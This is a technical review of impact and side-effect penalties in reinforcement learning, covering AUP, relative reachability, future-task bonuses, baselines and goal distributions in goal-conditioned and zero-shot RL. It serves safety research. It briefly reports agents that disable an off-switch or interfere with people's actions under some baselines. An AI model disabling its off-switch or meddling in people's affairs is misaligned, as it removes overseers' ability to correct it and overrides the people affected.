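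The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than that. In these worlds, penalties based on goals that ignored the side effect were often enough to prevent much of it, if the agent could learn the goals' values and the harm affected a large share of what the agent could do.

### Later versions choose their goals

In 2019, Turner and colleagues speculated that an agent with a limited view of the world would need only a few auxiliary goals, somewhat related to its task, to act conservatively. They imagined training a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. If a later penalty used the values learned for these tasks, the robot would avoid breaking vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment.

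Recent work has moved further from random goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of AUP in a design for systems that accept correction. The system has five objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher objective, whereas in the original AUP a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

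Nayebi's impact penalty also allows for uncertainty about the state of the world. The designer supplies k auxiliary utilities, u₁ to u_k, each between 0 and 1. The penalty is

(1/k) · Σ_i |expected u_i before the action − expected u_i after it|

One suggested utility is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't, and another could concern the power supply. If an action lowers the chance that the switch works from 95% to 60% and doesn't affect the power supply, the penalty averaged over the two utilities is 0.35/2, or 0.175.

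This formula differs from AUP more than its name suggests, because it compares the utilities themselves rather than how well the agent could pursue them. It protects an ability only if the designer writes a utility about that ability, as with the off-switch. It also defines doing nothing to mean that the world stays exactly as it is. That is harmless in a game with one move, but in a world that changes on its own, it could bring back the failure of the starting-state baseline, which led the robot to block the pallet.

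Nayebi writes that the proofs don't require specific auxiliary utilities, only diverse ones. But the proofs concern whether the system keeps the penalty low, not whether a low penalty protects anything people value. If the only auxiliary utilities concern the off-switch and the power supply, breaking a vase adds no penalty. For language models, Nayebi proposes measuring the penalty as a distance between the model's internal states, and says this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data, and extending the penalty to robot control and code generation is still unfinished.

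*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also gives protection priority over the task, but through a constraint rather than AUP's penalty. The agent first rules out actions that would do unacceptable harm to the person in its care, then chooses among the rest according to its own objective. The paper also works out when a penalty would be sufficient. With the constraint, the designer needs a definition of harm to that person instead of a random sample of goals to stand in for the person's interests.

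## Penalties based on reachable states and future tasks

Random reward functions are hard to learn in large worlds, and few resemble anything a person would ask for. A designer can instead use goals that each consist of reaching a particular state of the world. Researchers call the optimal value of such a goal the state's reachability. In a deterministic world, this is γ^n for a state n steps away.

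### Returning to the starting state

The simplest version has a single goal, returning to the starting state. Researchers in safe exploration, who try to keep agents from doing damage while they learn, have used it to discourage irreversible actions. It works if the agent can finish its task without doing anything irreversible. For example, a robot can return to the starting state if it walks around a vase, but not if it breaks the vase.

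This method fails when the task itself is irreversible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette. After the first egg breaks, the starting state is out of reach, so the only goal has a value of 0. That value can't fall any further, even if the robot sets the kitchen on fire. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would be no better, because it would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

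The same happens in the Box world, a small grid much like AUP's Options test. The shortest route leaves a box stuck in a corner. A slightly longer route keeps the box movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the original arrangement. Since neither route lets the agent return to the starting state, an agent with this single goal takes the shortest one.

### A goal for every state

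Relative reachability spreads the weight over all states. It compares the agent's current state, s, with the baseline state, b, where the world would be by default:

Penalty = (1/|S|) · Σ_g max(R(b, g) − R(s, g), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(s, g) is the reachability of state g from state s. Each state has the same weight, and only losses of reachability count. In the Box world, once the agent pushes the box into the corner, it can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so the penalty gives it a reason to take the longer route.

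Ignoring gains also removes a perverse result of the plain average, under which breaking a vase scored better because it brought the 512 arrangements of its three pieces a step closer. Relative reachability counts only the loss of the eight states with an intact vase. At γ = 0.9, each is worth 0.9, so the penalty is 7.2/520, or about 0.014. If the vase would break into four pieces, there are 4,096 broken arrangements and the penalty is only 0.0018, although the owner loses the same vase. The designer has to strengthen the penalty to compensate for this dilution.

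In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people will want other things done in the same place afterward. At each step, the current task ends with probability 1 − γ, and a new task i arrives with probability F(i). F is the goal distribution. The agent receives a bonus for being able to do the new task:

Bonus(s) = β · p(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V*_i(s)

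The factor p(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Reversibility is the special case in which the distribution over future tasks puts all its weight on the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues' uniform distribution gives the starting state a weight of only 1/|S|.

### When the world changes on its own

This bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere with events it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a world of two states. For example, state 0 could be a sandwich on a plate, and state 1 could be the sandwich after a person has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sandwich at the next step, and the world stays in state 1 forever. The agent can prevent this by holding the plate out of reach.

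| Goal | Value in state 0 | Value in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich on the plate | 1 | 0 |
| Sandwich eaten | γ | 1 |

In state 0, the second goal is worth γ because the agent can let the person eat and reach state 1 a step later. Holding the plate is therefore worth F(0) + γF(1) at each step, while letting go is worth F(1). The agent interferes if

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes if the intact sandwich has at least about 1% of the weight. Even with γ = 0.5, one third is enough.

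The same inequality gives the threshold of 1/11 for the flowers in the original vase example. In both cases the agent compares the permanent loss of one goal with a one-step delay to the others. A designer who lowers the weight on the sandwich until the agent lets the person eat it would have to accept that the agent may destroy the sandwich too, because the goal distribution contains no information about who causes the loss.

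### The baseline as a filter

Krakovna and colleagues add this information by imagining a second agent. This reference agent follows the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for as long as the real agent has worked on its task. Both agents then pursue the same future task. The real agent gets its bonus only when both have reached the goal, so whichever arrives first has to wait. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the value of the goal in a deterministic world is

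γ^max(n, n′) = min(γ^n, γ^n′)

By default the person eats the sandwich, so the reference agent can never reach a state that contains it. The value of that goal is therefore 0 whatever the real agent does. The filter removes the goal from the distribution, and the agent now does best by letting the person eat. Krakovna and colleagues prove more generally that, in a deterministic world with no task reward, no policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy.

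The filtered bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability. For one goal, the loss in reachability is

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n) = γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The first term depends only on the baseline, so the agent reduces the penalty by exactly as much as it increases the bonus. This holds only if both measures use the same baseline and weights. If the world changes on its own, the task must also take the same time whatever the agent does, because the baseline state changes with time.

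The filter caps the value of each remaining goal at what the baseline would allow. The table shows the vase example after two steps, with this cap applied.

| Goal | Standing still | Walking through, capped | Walking around, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at the desk | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flowers in the vase | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Floor clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The robot no longer gets credit for being closer to the desk. Walking around therefore earns the larger bonus if the flowers have any weight, whereas before their weight had to exceed 1/11. Listing ten versions of the desk goal reduces the flowers' share of the weight from a third to a twelfth, but it can't change which route earns the larger bonus. The bonus must still be large enough to make up for reaching the desk a step later.

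### Where the filter goes wrong

A bad baseline can leave goals that people care about out of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. A reference agent that does nothing would crash and couldn't reach any state with clean seats, so the real agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on them.

The designer must also decide when the baseline starts. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favored restarting it at every step, as AUP does, but in 2020 they argued against this. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so a baseline that restarts at each step excludes every goal involving an intact vase. The agent then gains nothing by closing the door, even if it was penalized for opening it.

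A baseline that starts with the task keeps those goals, but it can also lead an agent to undo useful work, like the robot that put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna told Daniel Filan on AXRP in 2021 that the task reward could prevent this if the agent received it for every moment the vase is intact instead of for the rescue. She was still dissatisfied with this baseline because an agent that works for years would have to compare the actual world with one in which it had done nothing for years, and that imagined world becomes less relevant over time.

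Chance events cause a further problem. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person, but it shouldn't break the vase in the other 90% of cases either. Suppose that chance events affect the real agent and the reference agent independently, and that the only goal is an intact vase within immediate reach. The probability that both vases survive is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the real agent does nothing and 0.9 if it guards its vase, so it again has a reason to interfere.

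Using the same chance events for both agents would solve this. The person would then knock over both vases or neither, and the probability would be 0.9 with or without a guard. Krakovna and colleagues suggest doing this by fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. They don't know how to do the equivalent outside a simulator.

### Results in small worlds

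In a later version of the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with AUP's measure, using the same baselines and the same treatment of gains for both so that only the goals differed. Turner and colleagues' tests of AUP had not included this comparison.

The two methods behaved almost identically. Both protected the box under every baseline. In the Sushi world, both took the dish off the restaurant's conveyor belt when the baseline was the starting state, but not under the other baselines. When the baseline was inaction, both disabled an off-switch if only losses counted, but not if gains counted too. In these worlds, the baseline and the treatment of gains mattered more than the choice between the two sets of goals. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using a score that included safety, which a designer couldn't do without knowing the side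 effect in advance.

The 2020 experiments avoided this by using the largest β that still let the agent complete its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has since proposed adjusting a penalty's strength while the agent runs, with guarantees on how often violations occur.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus in Sushi, Box and a world with a vase on the shortest path. They also used two versions of Soko-coin, a puzzle in which the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The coins disappear when collected, so completing the task is irreversible. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode in the other environments.

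| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

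Reversibility helped only in the Vase world, the one case where the agent could avoid irreversible actions altogether. Its good result in Sushi comes from how that world was designed. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, the agent can't restore the starting state there even if it saves the dish, so the reversibility reward is always 0. If the agent could restore the starting state by interfering, it would have a reason to interfere.

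With exact values and a baseline, the future-task agent made no mistakes in the four worlds where the computation was feasible. With learned values, it caused about a quarter of the possible side effects in the smaller Soko-coin puzzle and a third in the larger one. The learned version also used a lower discount factor, 0.95 instead of 0.99, so learning errors may not explain the whole difference.

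### Learning the values of many goals at once

Exact values require a table with an entry for every pair of states, or 100 million entries for a world with 10,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the table with a goal-conditioned value function, a single learned function that estimates a goal's value from a given state. Its design is called a universal value function approximator. One small neural network turns the current state into five numbers, and another does the same for the goal. The function multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1.

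Training relies on a consistency rule. When the agent moves from state x to state y, the value at x for any goal it has not yet reached should be γ times the best value available from y. After each move, the training program picks ten goals and adjusts the networks to bring their estimates closer to this rule. One move can therefore update the estimates for many goals, including ones the agent wasn't pursuing.

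The ten goals come from a stored set of 100 states that the agent has encountered. Each time the agent encounters a state outside the set, that state has a 1% chance of replacing a stored one. A state it encounters 100 times therefore has a 63% chance of becoming a training goal, and a state it never encounters cannot become one.

This changes the goal distribution without changing the formula. The definition still gives equal weight to every possible state, but the function learns mainly about states that the agent visits often. If nobody puts flowers in the vase during training, no training goal includes flowers. The bonus may still protect the vase, since breaking it rules out the familiar states with an empty vase. But it would not protect a rarely used fire extinguisher in a cupboard that the robot never opens.

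### How current methods choose goals

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning has grown into a large field since 2020, and its researchers also have to choose a distribution of training goals. They mostly want agents that reach goals well, so the distribution they choose may be unsuitable for measuring lost options.

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, describe hindsight relabeling as ubiquitous. With this method, if an agent sets out for the supermarket and passes the dentist, the training program can treat the trip as a successful attempt to reach the dentist. *OGBench* (2024), a widely used set of tests for agents that learn from recorded data, combines this with other sources of goals when training value functions. It uses the current state as the goal 20% of the time, a later state from the same recording 50% of the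 time, and a random state from the whole dataset 30% of the time. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses the same proportions.

At least 70% of these goals are reachable by construction, because the recorded agent was already at the goal or reached it later. A side-effect penalty depends on the remaining goals, because only they can include unreachable ones. The function needs examples of unreachable goals to learn that, after a vase breaks, states with the vase intact must have a value of 0. If it estimates 0.5 instead, the penalty for losing a goal that was worth 1 is half what it should be.

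Researchers in recent work often try to remove such examples. In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, Yang and Pajarinen (2025) observe that pairing states with random goals produces many impossible combinations, which worsen the agent's performance. They train a classifier to recognize goals that are probably reachable and use those more often. This improved success on six robotic tasks, by nearly 50% in one case. The same change would leave a penalty with fewer training examples of the losses it has to detect.

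*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making an agent explore. The method scores each candidate goal by dividing its reachability by the number of earlier visits, and the agent pursues the goal with the highest score. Dividing by visits counteracts the bias toward familiar states that affects a set like Krakovna and colleagues' 100 stored goals. But the candidates still come from the agent's past experience, and a goal that has become unreachable scores 0, so the agent stops pursuing it.

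Hindsight relabeling can also make risky actions look safe. Suppose a robot drops a vase 20% of the time when carrying it. If every training goal comes from what happened later in the same run, goals with an intact vase come only from runs in which the robot didn't drop it. The learned function then rates those goals as 100% attainable when the robot carries the vase, although the true figure is 80%. *GTRL* (2026) corrects this kind of bias by giving less weight to lucky outcomes and more to unlucky ones. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related overestimate when a failure ends the run, because the usual sampling method rescales the probabilities of the remaining goals as if the failure had not cut the run short.

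The length of the recordings also affects which goals are sampled. With γ = 0.99, OGBench's scheme draws later states an average of 100 steps ahead and replaces any draw past the end of a recording with the recording's last state. From the middle of a 200-step recording, this happens about 37% of the time. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses more random goals for short recordings and chooses later states uniformly.

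Training on random goals can also hurt an agent's performance. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained agents on different mixtures of goals and then tested them all on the same nearby targets. Agents that learned by imitation did much worse after training on distant goals, while those that learned from rewards were less affected. Mixing in unrelated goals hurt every method they tested. They argue that this happens because a distant or unrelated goal provides little information about which action to take now, so the agent learns to pay less attention to goals in general.

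This finding concerns the policy, which chooses actions, whereas a penalty requires only the value function. OGBench already trains the two differently, using random goals for the value function but, on most datasets, only later states from the same recording for the policy. A designer could likewise raise the share of random goals for the value function without making the agent worse at its task.

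An exact state is often a poor goal. In Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, the agent never sees the same view twice. Matthews and colleagues instead listed 512 conditions, such as standing next to a furnace or owning a stone pickaxe, and weighted them equally. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) takes goals from recorded states but specifies only some of their features, such as an object's position but not the robot arm's. Krakovna recommended on AXRP describing states as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences people care about.

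Matthews and colleagues' network estimates the values of all 512 goals in one pass, which takes only 34% longer than training on a single goal. This would let a designer calculate a weighted average over all the goals without sampling from past experience. How much each item counts would still depend on how Matthews and colleagues wrote the list. The list has separate goals for different amounts of the same item, so if all goals had equal weights, an item listed in nine amounts would count nine times as much as a tool that the agent either has or lacks.

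## What reward-free training shows about goal distributions

A goal-conditioned value function covers only goals of reaching something. People also want robots to keep moving, or to fetch one object while staying away from another. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is meant to cover all such goals. Researchers first train an agent without rewards, on records of how its environment responds to actions. Later they give it a reward function, and it has to act well immediately. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) allow the agent only elementary computation at that point, with no further learning or planning.

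No agent of practical size can prepare for every reward function equally well, so these researchers also have to choose a goal distribution. Their tests on new tasks give some evidence about which choices work.

### The zero-shot objective

When the agent receives a reward function r, it compresses r into a short code z and then follows the policy π_z that it has learned for that code. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, defines the agent's performance as

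Performance = average of V(s₀), over r drawn from β and s₀ drawn from ρ₀

Here V(s₀) is the discounted reward that π_z earns under r from starting state s₀, the prior β is the goal distribution, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states. If the code could hold every detail of r and every policy were optimal, the sum would be the average optimal value that option-preserving agents use as a score. Zero-shot researchers keep the starting states fixed and improve the agent, while the designer of an option-preserving agent uses the same sum to compare states.

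Researchers rarely train for this objective directly, because they don't know which tasks will come. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the problem so that the tasks are unknown during training. Ollivier proposes training on priors that assume as little as possible, hoping that a mixture of them covers the real tasks. Even a prior that contains no information about people can be useful for training, because the agent still has to learn which states lead to which.

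Most current methods describe a state by a list of d numbers, its features φ(s), and approximate a reward function by a weighted sum of them:

r(s) ≈ z₁φ₁(s) + z₂φ₂(s) + … + z_dφ_d(s)

The code z is the list of weights. For each code, the agent learns successor features, which are the total amounts of each feature it will accumulate in the future, with later amounts discounted. The sum of these totals, weighted by z, is the value of the task. To find the weights for a new task, the agent uses linear regression to fit a weighted sum of the features to the rewards of sample states, often about 5,000.

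The resulting policy is optimal if the features can reproduce the reward exactly. But if no feature distinguishes a vase with flowers from an empty one, the agent can't represent a wish for flowers. A related method, forward-backward representations, learns the features and the values together. With good training data, it reached 85% of the performance of agents that Touati and colleagues trained on each task's own reward.

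### Four priors

In Ollivier's formulas, ρ(s) is the share of the training data that consists of state s.

| Prior | Random reward function | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Probability density proportional to exp(−½ Σ ρ(s) r(s)²) | Unrelated gains and losses in every state |
| Smooth (Dirichlet) | As above, but with the sum replaced by the average of (r(s_t) − r(s_t+1))² over recorded steps, plus α Σ ρ(s) r(s)² | Similar rewards in states one step apart |
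| Goal-reaching | r = 1/ρ(g) in one state g drawn from the data, and 0 elsewhere | Go to one place |
| Scattered | Rewards of c·w_i/ρ(g_i) in k states drawn from the data, with random weights w_i | Seek some places and avoid others |

The white-noise prior resembles the independent random rewards in Turner and colleagues' work, but it tends to give rarer states larger rewards, whether positive or negative. The reward in state s is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the state's share of the data. The standard deviation is about 1.4 for a state that makes up half the data and 10 for one that makes up 1%.

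The goal-reaching prior contains the same correction. The program draws goals from the data, so it picks common states more often, but it divides the reward for reaching a state by that state's frequency, ρ(g). The two factors cancel in the average of optimal values because ρ(g) · 1/ρ(g) = 1, so every state in the data counts equally, as in Krakovna and colleagues' uniform distribution over future tasks. A designer who draws goals from an agent's past experience could use this scaling to keep familiar states from dominating, but it can't help with states missing from the data.

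The smooth prior penalizes large differences in reward between successive states, and the constant α keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The penalty seems natural for positions in a room but is risky for accidents, since an intact vase can be one step away from a broken one. For example, a world might have only those two states, with the vase breaking halfway through every recording and α set to 0.1. If each recording lasts 100 steps, about 1% of the steps cross from one state to the other, and the two rewards have a correlation of 0.17. If each lasts only 10 steps, the correlation is 0.67. Under the prior, the broken vase then tends to have a reward similar to the intact one's, only because the recordings are short.

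Scattered rewards lie between goal-reaching rewards and white noise. With one target, they are goal-reaching rewards multiplied by a random weight. As the number of targets grows, they approach white noise if scaled suitably. Some weights are negative, so some tasks partly involve avoiding something.

### One policy for many wishes

Because the code is short, many reward functions share the same code and therefore the same policy. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of the reward functions that share it, weighted by their prior probability. The proof uses the fact that a fixed policy's returns add and scale with the rewards. Its average return over many reward functions is therefore its return on the average reward function.

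Suppose 60% of the wishes behind a code give a reward of 1 at every step for an empty vase, and 40% give 1 for a vase with flowers. The average reward per step is 0.6 for the empty vase and 0.4 for the flowers, so the agent throws the flowers out immediately. With γ = 0.9, the average return is 0.6 · 10 = 6. If the agent could learn the true wish after one step, waiting would raise the average to 9.4, because people who want flowers would get 10 and people who want an empty vase would get 9.

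Under the zero-shot objective, the agent gains nothing by waiting because it will learn nothing more about the reward. In Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's model of correction, this is the case where the probability that the reward is revealed later is 0, so the penalty for losing options disappears. An agent can therefore train on a very broad goal distribution and still have no reason to keep options open.

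Ollivier also considers a penalty on the variance of returns across reward functions. Under the white-noise prior, this penalty favors policies that spread their time over many states. An agent trained this way would be less inclined to commit to a single location, but it could still break things as it moves between states.

### The prior inside successor features

Ollivier shows that methods based on successor features implicitly assume a white-noise prior over rewards. These methods fit the reward to the features and then pursue the fitted reward, which is the best strategy on average if rewards are white noise. Under that prior, the part of the reward that the features can't reproduce averages 0 and is independent of the part that they can, so the agent loses nothing on average by ignoring it.

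The strategy can fail under other priors. Suppose an agent lives on a line of 11 positions, from −5 to 5, all equally common in the data, and its only feature is its position. The true task is to stand at 3. Linear regression on the goal-reaching reward gives z = 0.3, so the fitted reward is 0.3 times the position, and the agent walks past its goal to 5. An agent that assumed goal-reaching tasks would stop at 3, because only a goal at 3 produces the code 0.3. The two agents have the same features and code, and differ only in the goal distribution they assume.

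Anyone who used such a system to measure options would make the same assumption. Anything the features leave out has an expected reward of 0, however much its owner cares about it.

### Why broad priors can give narrow features

Researchers can also let training choose the features. In an earlier method called VISR, the agent learns to collect a feature, and the training program then raises that feature's value in the states the agent visits. Ollivier found that this loop almost exactly optimizes performance under the white-noise prior, although VISR's inventors had a different purpose. Ollivier also describes the loop's dynamics as "rich-get-richer", since states that already attract the agent become more attractive.

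The effect is clearest when the agent can jump to any state and has only one feature. The agent goes to the state where the feature is highest if z is positive and lowest if z is negative. Training raises the feature's highest value, lowers its lowest, and shrinks the others to 0. The trained agent checks the reward in two states and goes to the better one.

A calculation for 100 equally common states shows that this is the optimal use of one feature. The table gives the average reward per step, in units of the rewards' standard deviation.

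| What the agent knows about the reward | Average reward |
|---|---|
| One feature, +1 in half the states and −1 in the other half | 0.08 |
| One feature, concentrated on two states | 0.56 |
| The reward in every state | 2.51 |

A feature that covers every state gives the agent almost no information about any of them. Ollivier's result holds approximately in any world where the agent can reach every state and stay there, if γ is close to 1. It also holds for the smooth prior, which affects only which two states are chosen. These states will tend to be far apart, because nearby states have similar rewards.

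When used to preserve options, a broad goal distribution protects only what the agent's code can express. The prior in this example gives all 100 states equal importance. But if an accident puts one of the other 98 out of reach, the trained agent's expected performance doesn't change, so a penalty on losing performance would be 0.

Goal-reaching tasks have the opposite effect on training. A feature that is 0 almost everywhere would miss most goals, so the features have to distinguish locations throughout the space. Ollivier therefore recommends mixing priors, which only requires alternating between them during training, but says it is unclear how far mixing solves the problem.

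### Mixing random rewards

An earlier experiment offers some evidence on mixtures. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that takes 32 states and their rewards and outputs a code. They trained a second network to predict the rewards of other states from that code, then trained a policy to act on the codes.

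They drew the training rewards in equal parts from three families:

- goal-reaching rewards, which cost the agent 1 point per step until it arrives
- random linear functions of the numbers that describe the state, most of which the program sets to 0 to favor simple functions
- small neural networks with random weights

In one test, a four-legged robot had to move through a maze. Frans and colleagues gave each version of the agent the same amount of training, but on a different subset of the families.

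| Test | Goals only | Linear only | Networks only | Goals and linear | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a location | 66.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| Move in a direction | 6.6 | 55.5 | −6.6 | 67.1 | 55.2 |
| Collect randomly placed rewards | 23.5 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
| Follow a path | 8.3 | 50.5 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 |

An agent trained only on goals was the best at reaching locations but nearly useless at following paths. Training on a mixture of reward families made it somewhat worse at reaching locations but competent at most of the tests. The evidence for including all three families is weaker than the evidence for mixing goals with linear functions, because the average scores for these two mixtures differ by 0.4 points and each varied by about 7 points between training runs.

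The average row also depends on a goal distribution, since it weights the four kinds of test equally. If more than about two thirds of the tests involved reaching locations, the agent trained only on goals would have a higher average than the one trained on all three families.

Frans and colleagues call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and say it is unclear whether an optimal general prior exists. They made some choices for practical reasons. In the maze, for example, they removed the robot's position from the random linear functions because its large values made training unstable. A designer who used those functions to measure options would have left location out of a third of the goals for a reason unrelated to what people want.

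### Goals taken from recorded behavior

The standard choice is still to draw the weights in z at random. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes training on randomly sampled task vectors as the way to represent arbitrary tasks. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding features broadens the range of training tasks. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, found that adding features can ruin the agent when the weights are random.

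Their explanation is that a body can do far fewer things than a long list of features can describe. They prove that if all directions of z are equally likely, then

Average variance of returns between policies = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

The λs measure how much achievable behavior varies along each independent direction in the space of features. If they add up to 5, the average variance is 0.1 with 50 features and 0.005 with 1,000. When the variance is that low, all policies earn almost the same return on a typical random task, and training noise hides the small differences. Bendib and colleagues call this signal dilution.

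They instead derived tasks from the training data. Their program takes a stretch of recorded behavior, adds up its discounted features, and scales the result to length 1. This gives the task vector under which that stretch earns the most reward. The program then fits a distribution to many such vectors and draws training tasks from it.

The experiments compared training on tasks drawn from the data with training on random tasks, using three simulated bodies and several methods for learning features. Tasks from the data gave better results in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar results in the other two, with an average improvement of 20%. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on random tasks nearly failed on two of the bodies, while agents trained on tasks from the data stayed fairly stable. Adding random tasks to those from the data made almost every agent worse.

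This contrasts with the maze results, where mixing helped. One difference is that Frans and colleagues mixed families that trained different abilities, while most of Bendib and colleagues' random vectors led to very little learning. The tests also favored behavior like that in the data, because they consisted of walking, running, jumping and similar movements that a recorded body had probably performed at least partly.

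Signal dilution also matters for side-effect penalties. If every achievable behavior earns about the same under some goal, losing some of those behaviors barely changes how much the agent can earn under that goal. The division in AUP's penalty can rescale this small change, but it can't recover the change when learning errors are much larger. This may be part of why AUP caused more side effects in SafeLife when its auxiliary goals combined more numbers per picture.

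Taking goals from recorded behavior probably wouldn't solve that problem. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that feasible but rarely recorded behaviors may get too little weight. If the robot in the recordings usually walks through the vase, most of the extracted goals will favor rooms where the vase is broken. The distribution then includes the side effects it should help to prevent. Although training benefits from goals that resemble agents' usual behavior, a penalty has to protect things that agents tend to ignore.

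### Preparing for the average or the worst task

All these methods aim at good average performance. A designer who distrusts every prior could prepare for the worst case instead. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed this worst-case approach for an agent that has to find its goal by trial and error. In each episode, the agent ends in some state and learns whether that was the goal. Once it has found the goal, it returns there in every later episode.

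If the agent ends in state g with probability q(g), it needs 1/q(g) episodes on average to find that goal. When the designer knows the probability p(g) of each goal, the average search is shortest if q(g) is proportional to the square root of p(g). For two goals with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the agent should therefore end in the first goal in 75% of episodes and in the second in 25%.

| Share of tries at the common goal | Average episodes | Episodes if the goal is the rare one |
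|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |

The square-root rule gives a 75% to 25% split. If the designer doesn't know the probabilities, an even split has the best worst case. Gupta and colleagues prove this for any number of goals, provided the world has no chance events and the agent searches in this simple way.

Their result justifies equal weights as protection against having the wrong probabilities, which is a better reason than claiming that all goals are equally likely. But this protection applies only to the goals as listed. If the list contains ten versions of the desk along with the flowers and the clear floor, the agent needs 12 episodes on average to find any particular one. Gupta and colleagues extend the argument to tasks that reward one exact course of events, which leads to equal weights on whole histories. Most of those histories may differ in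 ways nobody cares about, as in Turner's example of the frozen screen.

In the experiments, agents trained on automatically generated tasks learned new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch. Even rewards from a network with random weights helped in two of three simulated worlds. Tasks written by hand were sometimes better, but a badly chosen set often did worse than the automatic ones.

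### What skill discovery covers

The automatic tasks came from skill discovery, in which an agent learns a set of distinct behaviors without rewards. The agent maximizes the mutual information between its choice of skill and the states it visits. This resembles empowerment, which uses channel capacity and treats actions as the message.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed that each skill in such a set is optimal for some reward function, because the maximization selects only extreme behaviors, those as far as possible from the average. Under a mild condition, the set contains at most as many different skills as there are states, while the number of different optimal behaviors can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be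 up to 1,048,576 optimal behaviors but at most ten skills. In one example with three states, the method finds only two skills.

Adding more skills doesn't fill the gaps, because the extra ones duplicate skills the agent already has. A designer who treated each skill as a goal would therefore give no weight to most of what the agent could do well.

The skills do give a worst-case guarantee when the agent starts from them and adapts, instead of just choosing among them. Eysenbach and colleagues consider an agent that starts from the skills' average distribution of visited states and then adapts to a reward function chosen by an adversary. They add the reward the agent still misses to a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, and no other starting distribution has a lower worst-case total. The proof uses the theorem that equates empowerment with the smallest worst-case loss of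 a forecast. It also assumes a learner that can directly adjust how often it visits each state, which Eysenbach and colleagues call somewhat unrealistic.

### The price of covering every reward

An agent that must collect its own data can get a stronger guarantee, but it needs more exploration. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that explores without rewards and can afterward compute a nearly optimal policy for any number of reward functions, even ones an adversary designs. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and an allowed error of ε, every such method needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. For a single known reward function, on the order of SAH²/ε² are enough. With 100 states, preparing for every reward function therefore takes roughly 100 times as much exploration as preparing for one.

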